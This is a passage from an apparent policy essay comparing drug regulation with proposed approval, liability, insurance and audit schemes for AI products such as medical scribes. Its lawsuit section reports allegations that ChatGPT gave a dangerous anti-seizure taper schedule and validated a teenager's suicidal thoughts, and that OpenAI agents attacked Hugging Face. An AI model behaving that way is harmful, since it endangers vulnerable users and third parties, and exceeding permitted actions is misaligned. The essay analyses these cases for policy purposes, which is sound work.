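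A drug needed only one effective use to stay on sale, so more drugs passed in the end than the panels' figures might suggest. Some of the rejected drugs may have worked, because "ineffective" meant that a drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. Even so, about a third of the drugs failed, although their makers had met the legal requirement at the time. Most of the drugs reviewed were prescription medicines, so doctors' experience with them had not driven the ineffective ones off the market.

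Checking products already on sale also proved slow. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* states that a company may keep selling a drug while its case remains open. The agency made its final decision on one group of hormone tablets in May 2026, in a case first numbered in 1976, and a case on amphetamines is still open. Delay can be profitable for a company already selling its product, whereas one waiting for approval loses sales for every month the regulator takes.

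### What companies get in return for proof

A patent lets a company keep rivals out until 20 years after it applies. Drug companies apply early in development, and Katz cites an estimate that FDA approval comes on average eight years after a company gets its patent. In 1984, Congress gave back some of the lost time by letting companies extend a drug's patent by up to five years.

Data exclusivity rewards companies for producing evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Proprietary Rights in Pharmaceutical Innovation* explains that it stops makers of generic drugs from relying on the original company's test data. A generic drug contains the same active substance as the original, so the original company's trials are also evidence for the generic. Without some protection, a rival could sell the generic without paying for any trials. A new substance can get five years of exclusivity, a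 change to an approved drug three, and a drug for a rare disease seven. Biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, get 12 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Pharmaceutical Innovation*.

Scholars disagree about whether these are the right rewards. In *Does Pharma Need Patents?*, Syed (2025) notes that most scholars think the industry needs patents, but also considers phasing them out and relying on a revised form of exclusivity granted by the regulator. In *Rethinking the Role of Clinical Trial Data in International Intellectual Property Law*, Reichman (2009) instead proposes treating clinical trials as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. Companies would then have less need to recover the cost of trials through high prices.

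Insurance increases the reward for getting a drug approved. Patients care less about a drug's price when an insurer pays most of it, so a company with a patent can charge more. Whether an insurer will pay often depends on approval. Medicaid, the American public insurer for people on low incomes, has to cover nearly all approved drugs from companies that agree to give it rebates.

Katz argues that approval also benefits companies directly, because it certifies that a drug is good. Patients cannot judge most drugs even after taking them, and a doctor sees too few patients to separate a drug's effect from chance. Without a certificate from somebody they trust, patients would pay only what a drug of average quality is worth, as buyers do in Akerlof's market for used cars.

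Suppose a new drug earns $600 million a year if doctors know it works, but only one new drug in ten works. (These numbers are invented.) Without a regulator, doctors could not tell which ones worked, and any new drug would earn $60 million a year, or about $1 billion over 17 years of patent protection. Now suppose a regulator demands trials that cost $500 million and use up five of those years. An approved drug would earn $7.2 billion in the remaining 12 years, so a company that was sure of its drug would make $6.7 billion after paying for the trials. A company whose drug had only the average chance of working would expect to make about $0.2 billion, and would be better off without the regulator. A company would prefer the regulated market if it thought its drug had more than about a 21% chance of working.

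Approval also favours better drugs because they are cheaper to test. By the earlier formula for comparing two versions of a scribe, a trial of a drug that raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70% needs about 90 patients in each group. If the drug raises the rate to only 55%, the trial needs about 1,560 in each group.

Katz does not measure how much the certificate is worth, and says that studies of drug regulation had mostly left out the argument. The benefit goes to companies that would otherwise have struggled to prove their claims. Eisenberg (2007), in *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy*, similarly sees the agency as getting companies to do valuable research they would have too little reason to do on their own.

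### The price of proof

The estimated cost of bringing a new drug to market rose from $138 million in the 1970s to $1.3 billion in 2005, according to *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*. In 2016 Joseph DiMasi and colleagues put it at about $2.6 billion, using confidential data from ten companies on 106 drugs. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated a median of about $1 billion, using public accounts for 63 drugs, many of them from smaller companies.

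Both estimates include spending on drugs that failed and the return investors could have earned by putting their money elsewhere. That return made up nearly half of the $2.6 billion. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a typical pivotal trial, the kind on which approval depends, cost only $19 million. A drug usually needs more than one such trial, as well as earlier and smaller ones, but most of the total comes from failed drugs, discovery and the return investors forgo while they wait. The headline figures are therefore much higher than the cost of showing that a good drug works.

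Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 640 new drugs that had reached their final trials, and reported in 2016 that 54% of them failed. Inadequate efficacy accounted for 195 of the failures and safety concerns for 59. Companies therefore had to abandon about 30% of the 640 drugs because they could not show that the drugs worked well enough, even though all of them had looked promising enough in earlier trials for their makers to keep funding them.

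That 30% shows that a company's own confidence in its product, even after years of research, is weak evidence that the product works. It is not an estimate for AI products, because users can often see whether those products work. Its match with the invented chance of failure in the $10 million example is a coincidence.

### Drugs that arrived late or never

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the efficacy requirement had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half after 1962, and he blamed the stricter rules. He calculated that patients saved money on ineffective drugs but lost far more because companies developed fewer useful ones. In 1974 he estimated the losses that a two-year delay to various medical advances would have caused. Katz reports his figures as $2 billion for tuberculosis treatment, $150 million for polio vaccines, and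 several billion dollars and more than 100,000 lives for treatments of heart disease and cancer.

The review of older drugs explains part of the fall in the number of new drugs. If a third of earlier drugs were ineffective, a rule that stopped only ineffective drugs would have reduced the number of new ones by about a third. The number fell by more than half, so either the rule also stopped some useful drugs or something else contributed to the fall.

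Peter Temin replied in 1980 that the rules took effect gradually and so could not have caused the drop in the early 1960s. Other suggested causes were that chemists had already made the easy discoveries, that thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and that advances in pharmacology had made research more expensive. Some argued that the number of important drugs had not fallen at all. Henry Grabowski and colleagues considered all of these explanations in a 1978 comparison of several countries and still concluded that the 1962 law was the main cause.

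Approvals later recovered to 18.5 a year in the 1980s and 27.4 in the 1990s, although companies still had to prove efficacy. By then they had adapted to the rules, and advances in biology had opened new lines of research. Some of the delay had also come from the FDA rather than from the trials. After 1992, when companies began paying fees towards the cost of its reviews, the median time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. A regulator can therefore reduce the losses that Peltzman described without asking for less evidence, although nobody can count the drugs that companies never tried to develop.

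### Bad news after approval

Drug companies have to test their drugs, but they still have reasons to hide disappointing results. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals. The FDA regarded 38 of the trials as positive, and journals had published all but one of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but the published articles made the benefit look about a third larger than it was.

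Reporting later improved. In 2022 Turner and colleagues looked at four newer antidepressants and found that journals had published fair accounts of about half of the disappointing trials, compared with three out of 36 in the earlier study. A 2007 law that made companies register their trials and post the results may have helped.

In both periods, the FDA had seen results that doctors and patients had not. Eisenberg criticises the agency for keeping trial data secret, and *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* argues that the FDA should publish all of its safety and efficacy data with minimal redactions. A regulator can therefore keep the worst products off the market and still leave buyers unable to compare the ones it approves.

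Trials also miss rare harms. Studies done before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024). If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, it would affect about 2,000 of two million later users. Trial participants also tend to have fewer other illnesses than the patients who later take the drug.

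Post-market surveillance is meant to find what the trials missed. Patients, carers, doctors and companies can report suspected reactions, which regulators collect in databases. Investigators then try to establish whether the drug was responsible, for example by checking whether the symptom goes away when the patient stops taking it. Companies must also submit periodic safety reports. Balendran and colleagues cite an average of more than 1,300 drug recalls a year, over half of them for problems that could cause temporary or serious harm.

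Having an approved product can make a seller slow to accept bad news about it, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx. Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, those taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck said that naproxen probably protected the heart. The journal's editors later complained that the article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, and the authors replied that these had happened after the cut-off date. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, when a trial testing whether it could prevent growths in the colon found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo.

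Vioxx had brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003 alone, far more than the cost of a trial to settle whether the drug harmed the heart. Merck may have believed its explanation, and it paid for the trial that disproved it. But with so much money at stake, a company has good reason to favour the more reassuring of two readings of the evidence, and each extra year of sales exposes more patients to any harm.

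The FDA can ask a company to continue its research after approval, but it then has less power over the company because it can no longer delay sales until the studies are done. Its strongest threat is to withdraw the drug, which is hard to justify over a late report when patients may depend on it. Steven Woloshin and colleagues examined 614 of these post-approval studies for drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, about a fifth had not started and only a little over half were complete. Eisenberg criticises the emphasis on studies before approval rather than after it.

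### How AI products differ from drugs

A pill's composition stays the same, so one set of trials can support more than a decade of sales. An AI product may change every month. Balendran and colleagues note that regulators mainly approve "locked" medical AI, which does not change after approval. A supplier with a locked product can spread the cost of proof over more sales but must delay improvements, including fixes for safety faults.

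Some AI products also have no fixed purpose. The older drugs in the FDA's review had fewer than five approved uses each on average, so the panels could judge every use separately. A general chatbot may help with homework in one conversation and give medical advice in the next. A regulator could test the chatbot for a list of serious dangers but could hardly require proof that it works for every use. An AI scribe is much more like a drug in having a fixed purpose.

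Patients generally get powerful drugs through a doctor, who can refuse to prescribe them or stop the treatment. A chatbot's users decide for themselves whether to use it, and nobody checks whether they are among the people it is likely to harm. The effect of an AI tool also depends on how much its users understand and trust it, as Park and colleagues point out, so evidence from one hospital may apply less well to another than evidence from a drug trial would.

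Exclusivity would be a poor reward for most AI suppliers, because five years of protection is worth little when customers will replace the model with a better one within a year. Suppliers also need exclusivity less than drug makers do, because one company's test results do not show that a rival's different model is safe. But they still need some other way to recover the cost of testing. According to Katz, Eisenberg made this point about vitamins. Vitamin makers cannot profit from trials without patents, so requiring the same evidence for vitamins as for drugs would probably lead to fewer vitamins on sale rather than better ones.

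Repeating a test is much cheaper with AI than with drugs. To check whether a drug caused a symptom, a doctor may have to give it to the patient again, but a supplier can rerun a faulty summary repeatedly without endangering anyone. It can also test a new version on old recordings, as described earlier. These tests measure the quality of the product's output, but not whether users stop checking that output or how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a lonely person. Finding that out can take as long as a drug trial.

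More of the harm from AI products than from drugs falls on people who never chose to use them. Most of a drug's side effects fall on the person who takes it, and trial participants have agreed to accept the risk. If an AI model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, a trial among the product's users would miss much of the harm. Customers pay little for protection against harm to others, which strengthens the case for a gatekeeper, but this harm is also harder to measure in advance.

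### Proposals to approve AI before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed in 2023 that governments oversee the most capable general models the way the FDA oversees medicines. Developers would have to show at several stages that a model was safe, and regulators would examine the evidence directly. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, concluded that a regulator that controls market entry is useful partly because it makes companies produce information that would not otherwise exist.

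Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in 2024, arguing that drug-style approval would suit advanced AI badly if applied simplistically. A regulator would struggle to define the product when several companies might train, adapt and sell the same model. It would also have to judge dangers of unknown probability, some of which could affect people who don't use the product. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and develop better tests first.

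Peltzman's objection also applies to AI, because a rule that delays every product delays the good ones too. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a large prize. A team that skips safety precautions works s times as fast but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The teams are jointly better off skipping precautions when (1 − p) × s is greater than 1. If s is 1.5, this is true for any p below 33%. Between 33% and 78%, both teams would be better off with precautions, but competition leads them to skip them. Above 78%, they take precautions anyway. Penalizing every team that skips precautions therefore helps only in the middle range, and below 33% it makes the teams worse off.

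Han and colleagues would let teams choose whether to promise to take precautions, and punish only those that break the promise. But they count only the teams' own gains and losses. If a disaster also hurts other people, precautions become worthwhile for society at a lower level of risk, and a team that makes no promise can still cause that harm.

In 2026, some American officials publicly compared their plans for advanced models to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of President Trump's order would have made government vetting mandatory. The version he signed on 2 June instead asks companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Ropes & Gray's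 *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create any compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The White House said that oversight of all new models would chill free speech and innovation, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. An analyst at the Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but feared that officials could target companies they were in dispute with when choosing which models to examine. That danger would be greater if the government could also block a release. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a model had to do to pass, which limits the test's value as a certificate.

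OpenAI asked for more than Trump's executive order required, including compulsory government testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had both safety and business reasons, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and might shut out cheaper Chinese models.

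Several proposals in Congress would go further than the order. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* covers the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November that would make the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would require AI companies to have a public charter to operate. The table compares some of these proposals with the two drug laws.

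| Rule | What the company must provide | When it can release the product |
|---|---|---|
| Drug law of 1938 | Evidence of safety | After 60 days, unless the FDA intervenes |
| Drug law of 1962 | Evidence of safety and efficacy | Only after the FDA approves it |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Early access to the model, if the company volunteers | Whenever it chooses |
| American AI Security Act | The model, its safety tests and plans for its release | After acting on the NSA's advice, or if the NSA misses its deadline |
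| Anthropic's draft bill | Tests, safety plans and regular outside reviews | Unless a federal judge stops it |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Proof of safety in government tests, for high-risk systems | Only after federal approval |

Only Jayapal's framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, puts the burden of proof entirely on the company, as the 1962 law does. The American AI Security Act has a time limit like that of the 1938 law, normally 30 days and extendable by another 30, so a dangerous model could be released by default if an overworked agency missed the deadline. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Regulators would have struggled to stop Vioxx before its release under such a rule, because the evidence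 of its danger came later. But the draft requires companies to test, so they could not protect themselves by staying ignorant of the risks.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that it is not yet clear what the new majority will do about AI. The proposals so far concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. Some of these can be tested for in a month or two, whereas Vioxx's effect on the heart took much longer to establish.

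The order and the two bills aimed at the most powerful models would not make the supplier of an AI scribe prove that its notes were accurate, and would give companies nothing comparable to the exclusivity and insurance payments that help drug makers recover the cost of trials. The body that pays for a scribe could both require proof and reward it. If the NHS bought only scribes that had passed a common test on real consultations, a supplier with a good scribe would gain access to a large market by taking the test. Retesting software is cheap, so the NHS could also repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, which no drug regulator could afford to do with a clinical trial.

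## Whether courts, insurers and auditors change suppliers' incentives

Suppliers that can sell without anyone's approval may still have to pay for the harm their products do. In the first section's example, a scribe supplier that would bear only a tenth of a $100 million harm had no financial reason to spend $1 million a year on monitoring that cut the chance of that harm from 3% to 1%. Courts can make the supplier pay a larger share, and insurers can replace the risk of a rare loss with a yearly premium that depends on how careful the supplier is. Auditors can give customers and investors evidence of how careful it is.

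### How liability rewards care

A supplier may be liable for accidents however careful it was (strict liability), or only if it was careless (negligence). Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between these rules a core dispute about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Suppose monitoring costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million loss to patients from 3% to 1%, and that injured patients recover a share q of what they lose. Under strict liability, monitoring saves the supplier an expected $2 million times q, so it pays for itself if q is above a half. Under negligence, a supplier that monitors counts as careful and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so monitoring saves it $3 million times q and pays for itself if q is above a third. But patients also have to prove carelessness under negligence,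 which makes q smaller.

Judges often decide whether a company was careless by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented, much like the comparison of c with d × H in the first section. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the tug lacked a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a scribe supplier that didn't monitor its product could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals didn't either.

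Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for general models because it is flexible and takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth.

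Evidence from other industries suggests that liability changes behaviour but does not always make products safer. A 1994 American law ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once the aircraft were 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that this made accidents about 14% less likely, presumably because owners and pilots who could no longer sue took more care. The study could not show whether liability had led to better designs, because the aircraft had been built long before the exemption applied.

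Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened to medical implants after a small manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each one. DuPont won after years of expensive litigation, but it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants then fell sharply. A model provider that feared lawsuits over AI medical scribes might likewise refuse to serve medical firms instead of making its model safer for them.

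### Proving that the product caused the harm

An injured person generally has to show that the supplier's fault more likely than not caused the injury, so a supplier may pay nothing for a fault that less than doubles a risk, however many people it hurts. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors diagnose a certain cancer late in 10% of patients when they write their own notes and in 15% when they use a carelessly made AI scribe. Among 1,000 patients whose doctors use the scribe, it causes 50 of the 150 late diagnoses, but nobody can tell which 50. Each of the 150 patients can show only a one-in-three chance that the scribe caused the delay, so all of them could lose their claims. If the scribe raised the rate to 25%, each patient diagnosed late could show a 60% chance, and the supplier might have to pay all 250.

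Chatbots leave better evidence than scribes because their conversations are saved. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy. Her parents allege that in January 2026 ChatGPT gave her a daily schedule for cutting her anti-seizure medicine from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days. She died about two days after her last dose. The New York Times found that she expressed concern about the schedule at least 158 times, and her neurologist said he would not have considered such a schedule.

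Even with that record, the parents have to show that she would probably have lived if she had kept taking the medicine, and some people with epilepsy die suddenly even while taking their medicine. OpenAI has said that the model she used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. No court has ruled on the case.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, say ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI replied that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. If courts accept that defence for foreseeable behaviour by teenagers, OpenAI would save less in liability costs by making ChatGPT safer for them.

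### Lawsuits over chatbots to December 2026

The first prominent cases ended without a trial. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that such an app could count as a product, so the case could continue under product liability law, according to eWeek's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. The ruling does not bind other courts. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. Google was involved because it had paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and had rehired the founders. The parties did not disclose the terms, so other suppliers cannot use the settlement to estimate what a similar harm would cost them.

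Many more cases are under way against OpenAI, and none of the main ones appears to have reached a verdict. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* follows families whose cases are before a San Francisco court. Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped with a murder in Connecticut and a mass shooting at Florida State University. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against the company in one week of October.

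*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that the states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. A state suing over misleading marketing usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused any particular death. Such suits could therefore make suppliers pay for harms that individual victims cannot prove. They might also lead a supplier to advertise its product's safety less instead of improving it.

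California's suit against OpenAI is about under-investment in safety. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of testing dangerous technology without adequate safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports his claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it had acted thoroughly and openly to correct the problem, and that the suit singled it out although all the main laboratories face the same problem. If they do, a judgment against OpenAI would give the others reason to spend more on safety too.

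### Who pays under contracts and European law

A supplier can use its contract to pass much of the cost back to the customer. Suppose a patient wins $5 million from a hospital over an error in a scribe's note, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to its yearly fee of $100,000. The supplier then pays 2% of the damages. Customers with enough bargaining power can refuse such terms. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that some AI suppliers have promised customers unlimited compensation to keep up sales.

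A contract between the supplier and the hospital does not bind the patient, who can often sue the supplier too. Disclaimers may also carry little weight with a jury. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, write that by trial, the injured person's lawyers have obtained the company's test data and internal discussions of the design, and can argue that the company chose speed over safety. All three are lawyers, and they describe how such trials unfold without counting verdicts.

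Courts may also divide responsibility among several companies. If a court split liability for the $100 million harm equally among the model provider, the scribe supplier and the hospital, monitoring would save the scribe supplier only about $0.7 million, so it would not spend $1 million on monitoring unless the other two contributed.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive limits several of these ways to avoid liability. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or loss of personal data can claim without proving that the company was careless. The supplier of a defective component, which could be an AI model, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and neither can use a contract to avoid paying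 the injured person.

Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to hand over evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. A company can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It cannot defend itself by saying that it did not look for the defect, which reduces the value of strategic ignorance.

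The directive also gives suppliers a reason to keep working on a product after the sale, because they remain liable for defects caused by their updates or by failing to provide a necessary safety update. But it does not cover a hospital's own losses, and it does not apply in England.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people sue under national negligence laws, including for harms that product liability law does not cover, such as discrimination by a tool that screens job applicants. The Commission abandoned it in 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge that decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

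### Damages larger than the company

A court cannot collect more than a company has. Even with full liability, a scribe supplier worth $10 million would bear at most a tenth of the $100 million harm, so it would not pay for monitoring.

The same applies to the largest laboratories if the harm is big enough. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a hypothetical example from AI policy writer Dean Ball, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth only $800 billion. Ball concluded that companies have little incentive to avoid such catastrophes if avoiding them costs money now. He has since joined OpenAI to lead a new policy team, as he announced in *That Untravell'd World* (2026).

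Baker thinks "little incentive" is too vague and estimates how much incentive remains. He assumes that the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and that the company would be bankrupt once it owed $400 billion. The expected loss is then $500 million for society but only $40 million for the company. In Baker's model, each dollar spent on safety reduces the risk by less than the dollar before. His results correspond to a company that chooses its spending x, in millions of dollars, to minimise

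V × e^(−x/8.7) + x

where V is its expected loss if it spends nothing. The best choice is x = 8.7 × ln(V/8.7), which is $13.3 million for the company and $35.2 million for society. The company would therefore spend 38% of the right amount while bearing only 8% of the expected loss, because the first safety measures are so effective that they are worth buying anyway. The measures it skips still matter, since the chance of the attack would be about 1 in 46,000 instead of 1 in 575,000.

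In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, suggests that courts add punitive damages when an accident shows that a company risked something far worse. He points out that a company that killed a million people could not pay the damages, and that no plausible insurance policy would cover them. If a $10 million accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $5 trillion disaster, the court would add $500 million. This would restore the incentive to prevent such disasters, but only if lesser accidents came first and judges could estimate the probabilities.

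Another proposal, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier companies jointly pay whatever the responsible company could not. If five companies could each pay $400 billion, victims of the $5 trillion attack would recover 40% of their losses instead of 8%. The company at fault would still lose no more than $400 billion, so the extra incentive would have to come from pressure by its rivals, who would have reason to demand better safety. American nuclear operators already share the cost of a serious accident similarly, and in return the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps their liability. Kierans and colleagues stress that a cap on payments does not limit the damage an accident can do.

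### Whether premiums reward safer suppliers

Insurance could give a supplier a reason every year to prevent a rare accident. If an insurer covered the whole $100 million harm and knew whether the supplier monitored its scribe, it could charge about $3 million a year without monitoring and $1 million with it, plus its own costs. The supplier would then save $2 million in premiums by spending $1 million on monitoring. But if the insurer charged the same premium either way, monitoring would save the supplier nothing, and insurance would remove the incentive that liability had created.

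Supporters point to property insurance. Tomei and colleagues report that rising premiums led owners of commercial buildings to install new roofs and make other improvements, which helped them negotiate better rates. An insurer can inspect a roof much more easily than it can assess a language model's safety.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to help that market grow, believing that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward customers for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this did not happen. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They ask about security in long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. Attackers also change their methods, so past claims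 are a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led to large premium increases.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, because technical assessments are expensive and insurers competing for new customers will avoid them. Insurers may also prefer not to collect detailed incident reports, in case injured people's lawyers obtain them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules imposed in advance are likely to change much.

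Still, according to Tech Policy Press, insurers helped make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) a standard precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers sometimes require it. This suggests that insurers can spread simple precautions that they can name in a policy, such as logging what a scribe does. They are less likely to reward a supplier for investigating incidents thoroughly.

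Many insurers have responded to AI by refusing to cover it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader one. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim. It cites an assessment that generative AI fails three of the nine usual tests of whether a risk is insurable and struggles with five more.

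Shared models are another problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 20. If all the hospitals use the same model, a single fault might produce 1,000 claims at once. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to cover the most extreme losses. Investors would lose their money if a specified disaster occurred, so they would demand higher interest from laboratories they thought more dangerous. They would need to know as much about those laboratories as an insurer would.

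An uninsured supplier bears its own losses, so exclusions can strengthen its incentive to be careful, provided it has enough money to lose. New insurers are also offering AI policies. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by LawAI, an employee of one such insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, names Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the others. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell well below its earlier level. Pricing such a policy requires measuring the chatbot's accuracy first. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that such guarantees can work for narrow tasks, and summarising consultations may be narrow enough.

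### Who chooses the auditor

An audit can lower the total cost of proof because many customers can rely on the same one. If 30 hospitals each paid $250,000 to check 30,000 notes, they would spend $7.5 million for information they could all get from a single $250,000 audit. An auditor can also examine confidential material without the supplier having to publish it. Both benefits depend on the hospitals believing the auditor.

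Illinois law SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developer therefore chooses and pays the auditor. A compliance audit checks whether a company followed the required procedures, so a company could pass and still sell a model that harms people. The revenue threshold also exempts nearly all scribe suppliers.

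California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers would presumably have paid for it. It would have given them a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. Such a scheme could make safety work more profitable if certifiers were careful, but lax certification would remove the threat of those lawsuits with little benefit to the public. Another California bill, AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have required AI auditors to register with the state from 2027 before carrying out legally required audits, and would have let people report auditors' misconduct.

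Registration would not remove the auditor's conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor makes $50,000 a year from a supplier and expects to keep the contract for ten years if it passes the product, but lose it otherwise. Passing a bad product is then worth $500,000 to the auditor. If getting caught would cost the auditor $5 million but the chance of it is only 5%, the expected penalty is $250,000, so the auditor gains by passing the product. If officials rechecked enough audits to raise that chance to 20%, the expected penalty would be $1 million, more than the auditor would gain.

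In the Indian state of Gujarat, companies chose and paid the auditors who measured their factories' pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the plants in their experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the study does not show how much the source of the fee mattered on its own.

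Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to information that companies do not publish. In one pilot described by MINT Research, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not prepare the model for them. Under the Illinois law, an auditor who relies on documents the developer selects may produce little more than a certificate. If Illinois assigned the auditors from a pool that developers paid for, as in the Gujarat experiment, the audits would cost about the same and customers would have more reason to trust them.

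### What investors could learn from standard disclosures

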